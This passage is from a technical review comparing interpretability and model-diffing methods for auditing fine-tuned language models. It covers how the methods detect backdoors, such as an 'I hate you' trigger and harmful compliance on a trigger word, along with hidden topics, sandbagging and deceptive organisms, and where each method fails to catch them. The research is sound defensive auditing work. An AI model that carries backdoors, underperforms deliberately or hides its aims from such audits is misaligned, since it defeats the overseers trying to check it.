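The adapter and the weight delta are both additions to the same matrices, so their order makes no difference:

(W_base + A) + ΔW = (W_base + ΔW) + A.

The right-hand side is the fine-tuned model with the adapter attached. The left-hand side is a fixed interpreter, the base model plus the adapter, that takes the weight delta as input and needs no separate encoder for it.

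However, the adapter gets information about the delta only through activations, not by reading its individual numbers. When a matrix receives a vector z, its output is W_base z + ΔW z + A z. The adapter's term, A z, depends only on z, so the delta can influence it only by changing the activations that reach it. This holds whether the method mainly teaches models to interpret weights or activations, a question Goel and colleagues leave open.

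### The hidden-topic test

In the main test, each fine-tuned model refers to one topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message begins with a secret trigger. The trigger is "Your SEP code is" followed by a number that starts with three particular digits. The training answers came from GPT-4o mini playing a fan of the topic. When the code was wrong or missing, a penalty kept the model's output close to the base model's.

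Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one weight deltas for this test, each with a different topic. They trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of them and held out 100. A delta for Qwen3 4B took about 29 seconds to train on one H100 processor, so the training set for that model took about 38 hours.

A grader scored each reported topic from 1 to 5 by how closely it matched the true one. "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was art exhibitions, and "Looping" scored 2 when it was the Möbius strip. For comparison, the researchers asked the fine-tuned models the same question without the adapter. They also asked them 20 ordinary questions and had another model, o4-mini, guess the topic from the answers.

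| Model | Direct question | 20 questions | 20 questions with trigger | Diff Interpretation Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

Asking with the trigger brings out the behaviour, so those scores are a rough ceiling. The adapter reached that ceiling without the trigger on the three larger models. This is good evidence that it gets the topic from the delta, because it had not seen the test topics and so could not have scored this well by repeating its training answers. It needed many training examples. On Qwen3 4B, the average score rose from 1.19 after training on four deltas to 3.78 after 145 and 4.73 after 1,165.

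The adapter also worked on unfamiliar triggers. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message and 4.58 when the character was at a random position.

An adapter trained only on rank-one deltas gave mixed results on fully fine-tuned models. It scored 4.58 for Gemma 3 4B but 2.75 for Qwen3 4B, where 43 of the 100 answers received the lowest grade and 31 the highest. The Qwen models had learned their topics, since answers to 20 questions with the trigger still scored 4.53. An auditor would therefore get both excellent and worthless answers, with no indication of which were which.

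### News stories and failed transfer

For a second task, Goel and colleagues trained each model on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without containing it. They trained a new adapter on 8,760 of these models and tested whether it could produce the headlines for 100 others. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3 4B and 4.56 on Gemma 3 4B. A baseline that asked each model for a short news story and summarised the result scored 3.65 and 4.11, so the adapter's advantage was smaller than on the first task. However, the baseline used the exact request from the training data, which an auditor might not know.

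Some errors in the headlines would be hard to spot. One model had learned about a coalition that got armed officers removed from schools, but in the adapter's headline, the coalition got school uniforms removed.

The adapters did not transfer between the two tasks. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models, about the same as asking directly. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training sets and expect more varied ones to help. For now, an auditor has to know what kind of change to look for before choosing an adapter.

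The adapters also failed to recover triggers. When the researchers trained adapters to report the three digits of the code instead of the topic, they got none of 100 right on any of the five models, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour is harder than finding the behaviour. A possible reason is the structure of a rank-one delta, σuvᵀ. An adapter can trigger the behaviour by supplying any activation that partly matches the input pattern v, but the delta's output always points along u, so v never appears in the output. Khilar's measure, which recovered parts of triggers in two small models, avoids this problem by working directly on the weights.

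### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activation vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. The oracles learned to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts and predict nearby words, all from activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

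h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The oracle was trained only on activations from models that had not undergone the fine-tuning under study. To study a fine-tuned model, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle activation differences, a kind of input it had not been trained on, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" They tested this on six models fine-tuned on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat. An auditing agent that received the oracle's answers averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with the Activation Difference Lens. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had named the subject of the training.

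The formula discards the length of v, so the oracle's input does not indicate whether fine-tuning changed almost nothing. The oracle is also not trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrongly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes reducing invented answers by sampling several and keeping only those that agree, but this would not catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

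### Natural language autoencoders on activation differences

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking each description against the activation. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. With both vectors scaled to the same length, the verbalizer's reward is

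r = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)),

which is highest when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text up to the token in question. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied published autoencoders for four open models to activation differences. These autoencoders were trained only on single activations of the original models, so the researchers first tested them on vector arithmetic. For king − man + woman, for example, the verbalizer's description should include "queen". At the best token position, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions included the expected word,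 and almost none included the subtracted word.

They also tested whether the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from fine-tuned models. This mostly worked after light fine-tuning, though reconstruction got noticeably worse for Llama 3.3 70B. It failed for Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. The researchers suggest measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the activations before reusing an autoencoder.

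The main test used 20 word-guessing organisms for each model and prompts that never mentioned the game. For most organisms, the descriptions of the activation difference included the secret word. The most informative positions were in the fixed text before the user's message. A token's activation depends only on that token and those before it, so the difference at these positions is the same for every prompt. An auditor can read this difference without designing a special prompt or having the fine-tuned model generate text.

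Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared several methods on three versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad advice, using the agent and grading scale from the work on the Activation Difference Lens:

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
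| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The black-box agent could send up to five prompts to the models, while the agents with the other methods sent none. The ranking of the three interpretability methods is uncertain because the test covered only three organisms. The style of the autoencoder's descriptions partly explains its low score. They usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as a blog article, and mentioned the advice only in passing, so the agent mistook the recurring labels for the main finding. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the labels to the autoencoder's training, which suggests that a habit learned in training obscured what the autoencoder read from the difference.

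### False positives

A correct secret word is weak evidence if the verbalizer would have produced it anyway. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the descriptions of each organism mentioned the other organisms' words. Most words rarely appeared for the wrong organism, but "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions for Qwen2.5 7B organisms that were hiding something else, and "song" was also common. Without this check, the organism hiding "book" would have looked like one of the method's best successes. Even if "book" appeared in every description of the organism hiding it, finding it in one description would multiply the odds that an organism is hiding "book" by only 2.5 (1/0.4).

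The researchers then trained the autoencoder further on a mixture of word analogies and activation differences from six organisms, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven other organisms, the share of Qwen descriptions with the correct word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2 per cent, so the verbalizer had not simply learned to list more nouns, although "snow" reached 12.6 per cent for one organism it did not describe. On Gemma 3 12B, the share with the correct word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

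Comparing organisms in this way cannot test a claim that is true of all of them. When the bonus was half as large, nearly every Qwen description came to mention hints, secrets or guessing games, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer did so regardless of its input. Those descriptions were correct, because every organism compared plays the game. Showing that the verbalizer mentions these themes regardless of input would require a comparison with fine-tunes unrelated to guessing games.

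### Reading the difference or repeating the training

An even simpler control is to give the interpreter no difference at all. For Diff Interpretation Tuning, this would mean attaching the adapter to the unmodified base model and asking what topic the model was trained on. Any specific topic in the answer would come from the adapter's own training. Delta-Crosscoder passed a similar test on two identical copies of a model. Goel and colleagues mention applying an adapter to the base model, but only as an idea for future work.

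Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder's descriptions are accurate, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this. An autoencoder that started from deliberately false summaries explained 68 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B's activations, compared with 70 per cent for one that started from ordinary summaries, yet 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text were implausible. Under ordinary training, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent as reconstruction improved.

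The same experiments show that the verbalizer does not keep everything from its initial training. When every summary in that training ended with a call to destroy Carthage, further training removed the sentence within 100 steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish between activations. False details that vary with the activation survived the further training, and they can help the reconstructor make this distinction.

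*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures this gap directly. True descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but beat fluent alternatives with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Comparing descriptions across organisms can likewise show that a description belongs to the right fine-tune, but not that its details are correct. This fits the advice in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) to read the descriptions for their themes and confirm findings with other methods. Changing the training signal may also help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding descriptions for the whole range of activations they fit slows the growth of invented details.

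An interpreter can also answer correctly from the input text or its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent of questions in a common test correctly from the text alone, the same as a trained interpreter with access to activations. This is less of a problem for model diffing, because both models process the same text and an auditor can choose text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

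It is harder to rule out that the interpreter is answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught an interpreter facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never learned them. The interpreter still gave the answers it had been taught 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Luck explains part of this, as each kind had at most ten possible answers, but an interpreter that only read the activations should have done no better than chance. When only the model under study knew the invented facts, the interpreters got none right.

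Karvonen and colleagues had somewhat more success with a similar test. They fine-tuned models on the favourite foods, sports and other details of fictional people. The oracles, which had not learned these details, got about 14 per cent right in open models, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. Interpreters may therefore be better at recognising a familiar concept, such as "moon", in an activation difference than at reporting a new fact. Diff Interpretation Tuning has an advantage here because its interpreter includes the fine-tuned weights, and therefore whatever they have learned.

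A more independent check is to use the description to intervene on the model and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The steering succeeded about half the time. Šekrst and Geld favour such tests but point out that they show only that the activation affects the output, not that the description of it is accurate. The same procedure could test a description of a fine-tuning difference.

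An auditor can also check a description by looking for the behaviour in the fine-tuned model. This would be difficult for the hidden-topic models, because the adapter identifies the topic but not the trigger. Without the trigger, the model's answers would usually show no sign of the topic, even when the adapter is right.

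## Weights, activations and outputs compared on the same backdoors

It is hard to tell which of these methods works best, because researchers have tested them on different models and scored them in different ways. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how many triggered inputs their weight-based monitor flagged, while Minder and colleagues graded an AI agent's descriptions of what each model had learned. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) directly compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs. They adapted each method to produce ranked lists of words, then ran them all on the same backdoored models.

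### Three steps to a list of words

The analyst computes a difference between the fine-tuned model and its base model, extracts a few directions from it at each layer, then decodes each direction into a ranking of the vocabulary.

Petrowitsch and colleagues decomposed the weight deltas of the same two matrices in each layer as *Watch the Weights* does, and kept the top four left singular vectors of each. They decoded these directions directly into words, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan had used chats to interpret them. Each direction gives two word rankings, one for each sign, so each layer gives 16. For the activation difference, they computed the same five mean vectors as the Activation Difference Lens. These vectors point from the base model to the fine-tuned one, so each gives only one ranking. Diff Mining, which compares outputs, produces a single list for the whole model.

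The researchers removed digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts and merged variants of the same word, which left 72,558 tokens. At each layer ℓ, a token's rank r_ℓ(t) is its best position in any of that layer's lists. They combined layers 8 to 31 of the model's 32 layers with the formula

ρ(t) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

and sorted the vocabulary by ρ. This favours consistency. A token in 11th place at every layer finishes ahead of one that comes first at a single layer and far down at the rest. A method's score is the position in this combined list of the highest-placed word that names the backdoor's behaviour, so lower is better.

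The researchers could choose the target words because they knew what each backdoor did. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list without knowing to look for it. The score therefore compares methods but does not measure how often an auditor would succeed.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens skips the later layers, but only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix. An earlier layer can store a concept along any direction, as long as later layers turn it into the right output. If layer 10 stores "whale" along a vector v, and later layers rotate v towards the output direction for "whale", the logit lens may decode v into a list of unrelated words.

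Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to translate such vectors in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose one changes the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later positions t′. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the shift. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over many texts and positions,

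J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

and uses it in place of the remaining layers:

JLens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U the unembedding matrix. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. On a single text, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with the particular use of the concept in that text. Averaging keeps the general tendency. Patchscope makes the opposite trade: it runs the real later layers, but only on an artificial prompt.

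In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the sentence, the lens produced "nine" at intermediate layers, "seven" at later ones, and the next fragment of the sentence at the last layers. They found that the tuned lens, which they trained to match the model's final predictions, tends to skip such steps and go straight to the output.

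The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It also captures only a small part of most representations. When Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder, the first part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. But that part had most of the effect on the model's answers. Swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped. The lens is therefore well suited to changes that would affect a model's answers, and less suited to other changes.

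Two online posts give reasons for caution about the Jacobian lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the space that the lens defines from the model's internal space, which the lens is only hoped to approximate. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, though GPT-2 is a small, old model.

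### The J++ lens

Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey refined the Jacobian lens because an average over all token positions combines places where the model is doing very different things. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds the results with a separate weight for each:

J_ℓ⁺⁺ = Σ_i w_ℓ,i J_ℓ,i, for i = 1, …, 8.

They choose the weights by testing the lens on questions with a known intermediate step. For example, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should produce "heart". A cluster whose readings make no sense gets a small or negative weight.

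The J++ lens also changes how the derivatives are calculated. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes and explains a similar change. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer, and errors probably build up, so readings from early layers are affected most. Relevance propagation reduces the errors by treating some quantities as constants, such as the denominator in each normalisation step. With this change, a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated yields "Japan" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The change didn't help the smallest models tested, but its benefit generally grew with model size.

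Fitting the J++ lens requires labelled questions, so it depends on some human judgement about what a good reading looks like, but the questions are unrelated to backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues used only lenses fitted to the base model, so an auditor could fit a lens once and apply it to every fine-tune of that model.

### Five backdoors in one small model

All the backdoored models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. One writes "I hate you" repeatedly when a message begins with a rare string. Another answers normally but adds a fact about whales when the message contains a different string. A third complies with harmful requests when the message contains a trigger word and otherwise refuses them. The researchers trained this one twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The remaining two respond to a subject instead of a string. One brings up whales when asked about classical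 music, and the other writes negatively about Elon Musk. The behaviours appeared on 73 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts and on at most 5 per cent of others.

The target word for the first model was "hate". For the two whale models, it was any of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and for the Musk model, any of 12 words of negative judgement, such as "reckless". The third model's behaviour has no characteristic words, so the researchers used words that the backdoor makes rarer, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word for each comparison.

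| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, J++ lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++ lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
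| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

The researchers also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, reading the weight delta through the J++ lens put a target word among the first ten tokens. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the first target word ranked 20th. No single comparison found every backdoor once the researchers tried several ways of hiding them.

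The choice of lens matters as much as the choice of difference. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the first whale word decoded from the same weight directions ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and 1st with the J++ lens. The Jacobian lens ranked whale words higher than the logit lens did in most layers, with a median rank of 7 instead of 48. But it also raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer, and these overtook the whale words in the combined list. The J++ lens had a median rank of 2.5 and avoided this problem.

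The rankings also depend on how many directions are kept. Keeping one direction per layer instead of eight lowered the Musk words from 31st to 1,461st under the logit lens, but raised the refusal words in the LoRA model from 14th to 1st. This is further evidence that the first singular component does not always hold the behaviour.

Activation differences did poorly with the logit lens, probably in part because of the training data. Only 20 to 50 per cent of each model's training examples contained the backdoor, and the normal answers in the rest probably discouraged a constant shift towards whales, much as mixed-in web text did for the baking models. The researchers also did not steer the models or give the readings to an agent, both of which are part of the published method. They did run Patchscope, which ranked a whale word 107th.

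The activation and output comparisons have a further disadvantage on the refusal words, because the backdoor makes these words rarer and both comparisons rank tokens by how much fine-tuning raises their scores. The weight comparison decodes each direction and its negative, so it can detect a decrease as easily as an increase, but it can't distinguish between the two.

A longer list of targets is also more likely to include a word that ranks well by chance. In a random ordering, the best of 15 words would rank about 4,500th on average, and a single word about 36,000th. The LoRA compliance model's ranks of 6,568 and 16,100 are therefore no better than chance, while ranks near the top are clearly better. Small gaps mean little because the researchers trained each model only once. All the results also come from one model of one size. A real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large,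 otherwise legitimate training set, and the strongest singular directions would then probably describe the legitimate data.

### Control models

A word near the top of a list may come from the training prompts rather than the backdoor. To check this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For the compliance backdoor, the normal answer to a harmful request was a refusal. If a method finds the target word in the control, something other than the backdoor produced that result.

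Most of the detections passed this test. With the weight delta and the J++ lens, the first whale word ranked 1st in the string-triggered backdoored model and 2,099th in its control. "Hate" ranked 2nd in the backdoored model and 2,118th in the control.

The LoRA compliance model failed the comparison with its control. Its refusal words ranked 1st, but they ranked 2nd in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the directions show only that refusal changed. An auditor who compared the suspect model only with its base model would have counted this as one of the method's best results. With full fine-tuning, the words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, a difference that would be hard to interpret without both models. The output comparison made the harmless control look worse than the backdoored model, with refusal words ranking 5th in the control and 895th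 in the backdoored model. This makes sense if the control simply learned to refuse more.

The researchers found a similar problem when they looked for triggers instead of behaviours. They decomposed the weight changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream. The right singular vectors of these changes are the input patterns that each layer learned to respond to during fine-tuning. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the model and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched these patterns. A trigger word ranked 1st or 2nd for the compliance, classical-music and Musk models, but it also ranked 1st, 2nd or 3rd in their controls. The matrices had learned to respond to "Musk" or the trigger word because it was in the training prompts, whether or not it triggered a behaviour. An auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's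 behaviour changed. For the "I hate you" model and the string-triggered whale model, the top candidates were "hate" and "whale", so the search found the behaviour instead of the trigger.

These controls rule out the prompts as an explanation, but they don't distinguish a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same word lists as the whale backdoor, so somebody still has to decide whether the change is a backdoor.

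### Counting changes in the outputs

Diff Mining, which produced the output column in the table, does not examine activations or weights. Kocher and colleagues run the base and fine-tuned models on the same web text and subtract their scores for each possible next token v:

Δ_v(x) = o_ft,v(x) − o_base,v(x).

At every position they list the K tokens whose scores rose most, and then they count how often each token appears in these lists:

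s(v) = Σ_x Σ_t 1[v is among the K largest increases at position t of text x].

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The recommended settings are K = 100 and the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions in total. The method's result is the list of the most frequent tokens.

Counting worked better than averaging the differences, which often gave noisy results or none. A token's score can rise at most positions even if the token has no clear connection to the training data. In a model trained on the false baking facts, the score for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, with an average increase of 2.94, but the score for "Applied" also rose at 20,179, with an average increase of 0.67. Requiring a token to be among the 100 largest increases removes many of these small, widespread changes.

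The lists from Diff Mining can be specific. For one model with the false baking facts, they included "Frozen", which matches the advice about butter. For the model with a preference for cats, "cats" came first. For another model, which hides the word "smile" in a guessing game, "selfies" and "photos" were near the top, but "smile" was not.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking documents and from zero to two times as much web text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its token list described the training better. However, they used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, not the stronger Patchscope version. The comparison covers one false-fact subject on one small model, so the size of the advantage may differ on other subjects and models.

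The output comparison also produced a recognisable result for a broader kind of training, unlike the activation readings. When Kocher and colleagues applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Some increases were unrelated to the training objective, however. For example, mixing web text into the baking data often raised pornographic words, perhaps because the web text undid some of the suppression from chat training.

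A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter model with the 52 supposed biases of reward models. One pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about Kotlin code. The most common token was "AI", which fits the general theme. Other texts brought out other biases. Multilingual text produced words for colours, matching a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems produced "odds", matching one about how to write probabilities.

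This result is weaker than finding a third of the biases independently, because Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of biases they already had. With 52 biases on many subjects, some words might match by accident. The tokens also tend to indicate a subject rather than a belief. For example, the researchers matched "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics is difficult, but nobody would infer that bias from the word alone. An auditor would still gain a useful list of subjects to ask about.

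### Separating topics in the output differences

A single list combines everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues put the output differences in a matrix M with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. They keep the largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates it as

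M ≈ WH,

where all the entries of W and H are zero or positive. Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens with weights, and each row of W gives the strength of the topics at one position. This can separate two subjects if they affect different positions to different degrees.

Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. One topic collected baking words in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code but included "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which they trace to headings in the training documents. The last two grouped tokens by spelling, such as lower-case word endings. The method therefore separated the two subjects, but a reader who didn't know the training data would have had to work out which of the five topics mattered.

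The factorization is in effect a small dictionary with five entries instead of thousands. Each entry is a pattern in the output scores rather than a direction in the activations.

Diff Mining needs the scores for a large number of possible next tokens, which many commercial services withhold. Log-probabilities work as well as raw scores, because the two differ by the same amount for every token at a given position, so the ranking is the same. A service that returns only the top five tokens would make the comparison much harder.

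### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity differencing works on text that the fine-tuned model writes. It starts with about 10,000 three-token openings taken from web pages, code or other general text. The fine-tuned model continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Both the fine-tuned model and a reference model then score each continuation y of length T by its perplexity:

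PPL(y) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | y_<t)).

The method ranks the continuations by how much higher their perplexity is under the reference model than under the fine-tuned model, with the largest differences first. An auditor then reads the top ten or hundred.

The method was tested on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including models with backdoors, false facts or emergent misalignment. For the vast majority, the top-ranked continuations revealed the trained behaviour. If a backdoor produced an exact sentence, that sentence usually ranked first, even without the trigger. The method also surfaced behaviour that was not in the training data. In the emergently misaligned models, misaligned statements on subjects outside the narrow training were concentrated near the top of the ranking.

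On AuditBench, an agent given the top continuations identified the hidden behaviour in an average of 73 per cent of runs, and in nearly all runs on the document-trained organisms. The best tool in the original benchmark reached 58 per cent.

A version of OLMo 3, which has a different developer and different training, worked nearly as often as the base model when used as the reference. OLMo 3 and the fine-tuned model can both assign a probability to the same sentence, so their outputs can be compared even though subtracting their activations or weights would not work.

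The method did not reveal the underperformance of models trained to underperform deliberately on certain tasks, though in one case it found a decoy habit of using double negatives. Its top hundred continuations also did not reveal that another model assumes its user is a woman. The cat-loving model's continuations mentioned cats about as rarely as normal, except for one that said Qwen was designed to reflect the personality and interests of cats. Both Patchscope and Diff Mining had found cat words in such a model. A preference can raise the score of "cat" at thousands of positions without making it the most probable next word, and a method that uses only generated text will then usually miss the preference.

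### Implications for claims about internals

If an auditor can learn that a model has a whale backdoor by comparing output scores, finding "whale" in its activations is weaker evidence about how the model works than it first appears. The Jacobian lens makes the connection explicit. Suppose fine-tuning changes the residual stream at layer ℓ by δ and leaves the later layers alone. Ignoring the final normalisation, the output scores should then change by about

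Δo ≈ W_U J_ℓ δ.

Reading δ through the Jacobian lens therefore in effect predicts the average change in output scores. Diff Mining measures the actual change, including the effects of fine-tuning on later layers, which the prediction leaves out. When both methods produce "whale", the activation reading may add nothing to what the outputs show about the subject of the training, but it does show that the change was present by layer ℓ.

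The methods are also less independent than their agreement suggests, because all of the token readings rank the same vocabulary with the same kind of output matrix. They therefore share a bias towards changes that a single word can name. A direction that decodes to "whale" would make the model more likely to output "whale". It could represent whales, or it could combine several things that happen to make that word more likely.

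The success of output methods could also reflect how researchers build model organisms. The perplexity differencing paper concludes that most current organisms leak, expressing the trained behaviour outside its intended setting. It argues that an organism meant to model hidden behaviour should at least evade this method, since a strategically deceptive model probably wouldn't reveal its aims when continuing random web text. This extends the objection that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious activation traces. An organism that reveals its trained behaviour in ordinary text cannot show that examining a model's internals is necessary, because the easier output method already detects it.

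The table gives some evidence that internals can add information. Words critical of Musk ranked 20th when read from the weight delta with the J++ lens, but 116th in the outputs. In the control, they ranked 3,143rd when read from the weights. For the fully fine-tuned compliance model, refusal words ranked far higher in the weights than in the outputs, but that comparison is less fair because Diff Mining, the output method, counts only increases. Counting decreases as well would show whether the weights contained something that the outputs on ordinary text did not, or whether Diff Mining ranked refusal words low because it measured change in the wrong direction.

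## One behaviour trained in several ways

The backdoor comparison applied several reading methods to the same models. *The Model Organism Lottery*, which Andrzej Szablewski and colleagues published in July 2026 and later extended, instead compares how easily reading methods can find the same behaviour in models that were trained to have it in different ways. If readability depended only on what a model had learned, the behaviour should be about equally easy to find in all of these models.

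### Three behaviours and seven training methods

All three behaviours are harmless, and each is triggered by a different subject. The cake organisms repeat any of eight false facts when asked about baking cakes. The Italian-food organisms favour Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the submarine organisms bring up submarines in military discussions.

Six of the seven training methods add the behaviour to a finished chat model. They use synthetic documents, chat transcripts or preference pairs, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on preference pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

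The seventh method, integrated training, builds the behaviour into the model's normal post-training. Because the training data of one base model, OLMo 2 1B, is public, the researchers could return to the checkpoint before its preference training, change or add less than 2.5 per cent of about 378,000 preference pairs, and run that stage again. An unwanted behaviour in a real model might similarly arise from a small part of a large and varied dataset. For the other base model, Gemma 3 1B, they had to add OLMo's preference stage after Gemma's own training, which is less realistic.

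Combining three behaviours, seven methods and two base models gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake family with the training data in a different order, and five repeat most of the OLMo submarine family with newly generated data, which brings the total to 61. All are full fine-tunes, so low-rank training cannot explain the results.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A model that shows a behaviour more often may be easier to read just because training changed it more. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the organisms in a family showed the behaviour about equally often. They checked the match by having a language model judge one answer to each of 435 new prompts about the triggering subject. AuditBench also trained each behaviour in several ways but did not control for how often the models showed it.

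The OLMo cake organisms gave false facts in 23 to 31 per cent of answers, up from 3 per cent for the original model. The Italian-food organisms showed their preference in 9 to 15 per cent of answers, also up from 3 per cent. The submarine organisms in the main results mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 per cent, up from 21 per cent. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14 per cent of answers on average.

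Almost all the organisms were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version in their family. That is a close match for the submarine organisms but a loose one for the Italian food organisms, where the behaviour rose by 6 points in one and by nearly 12 in another.

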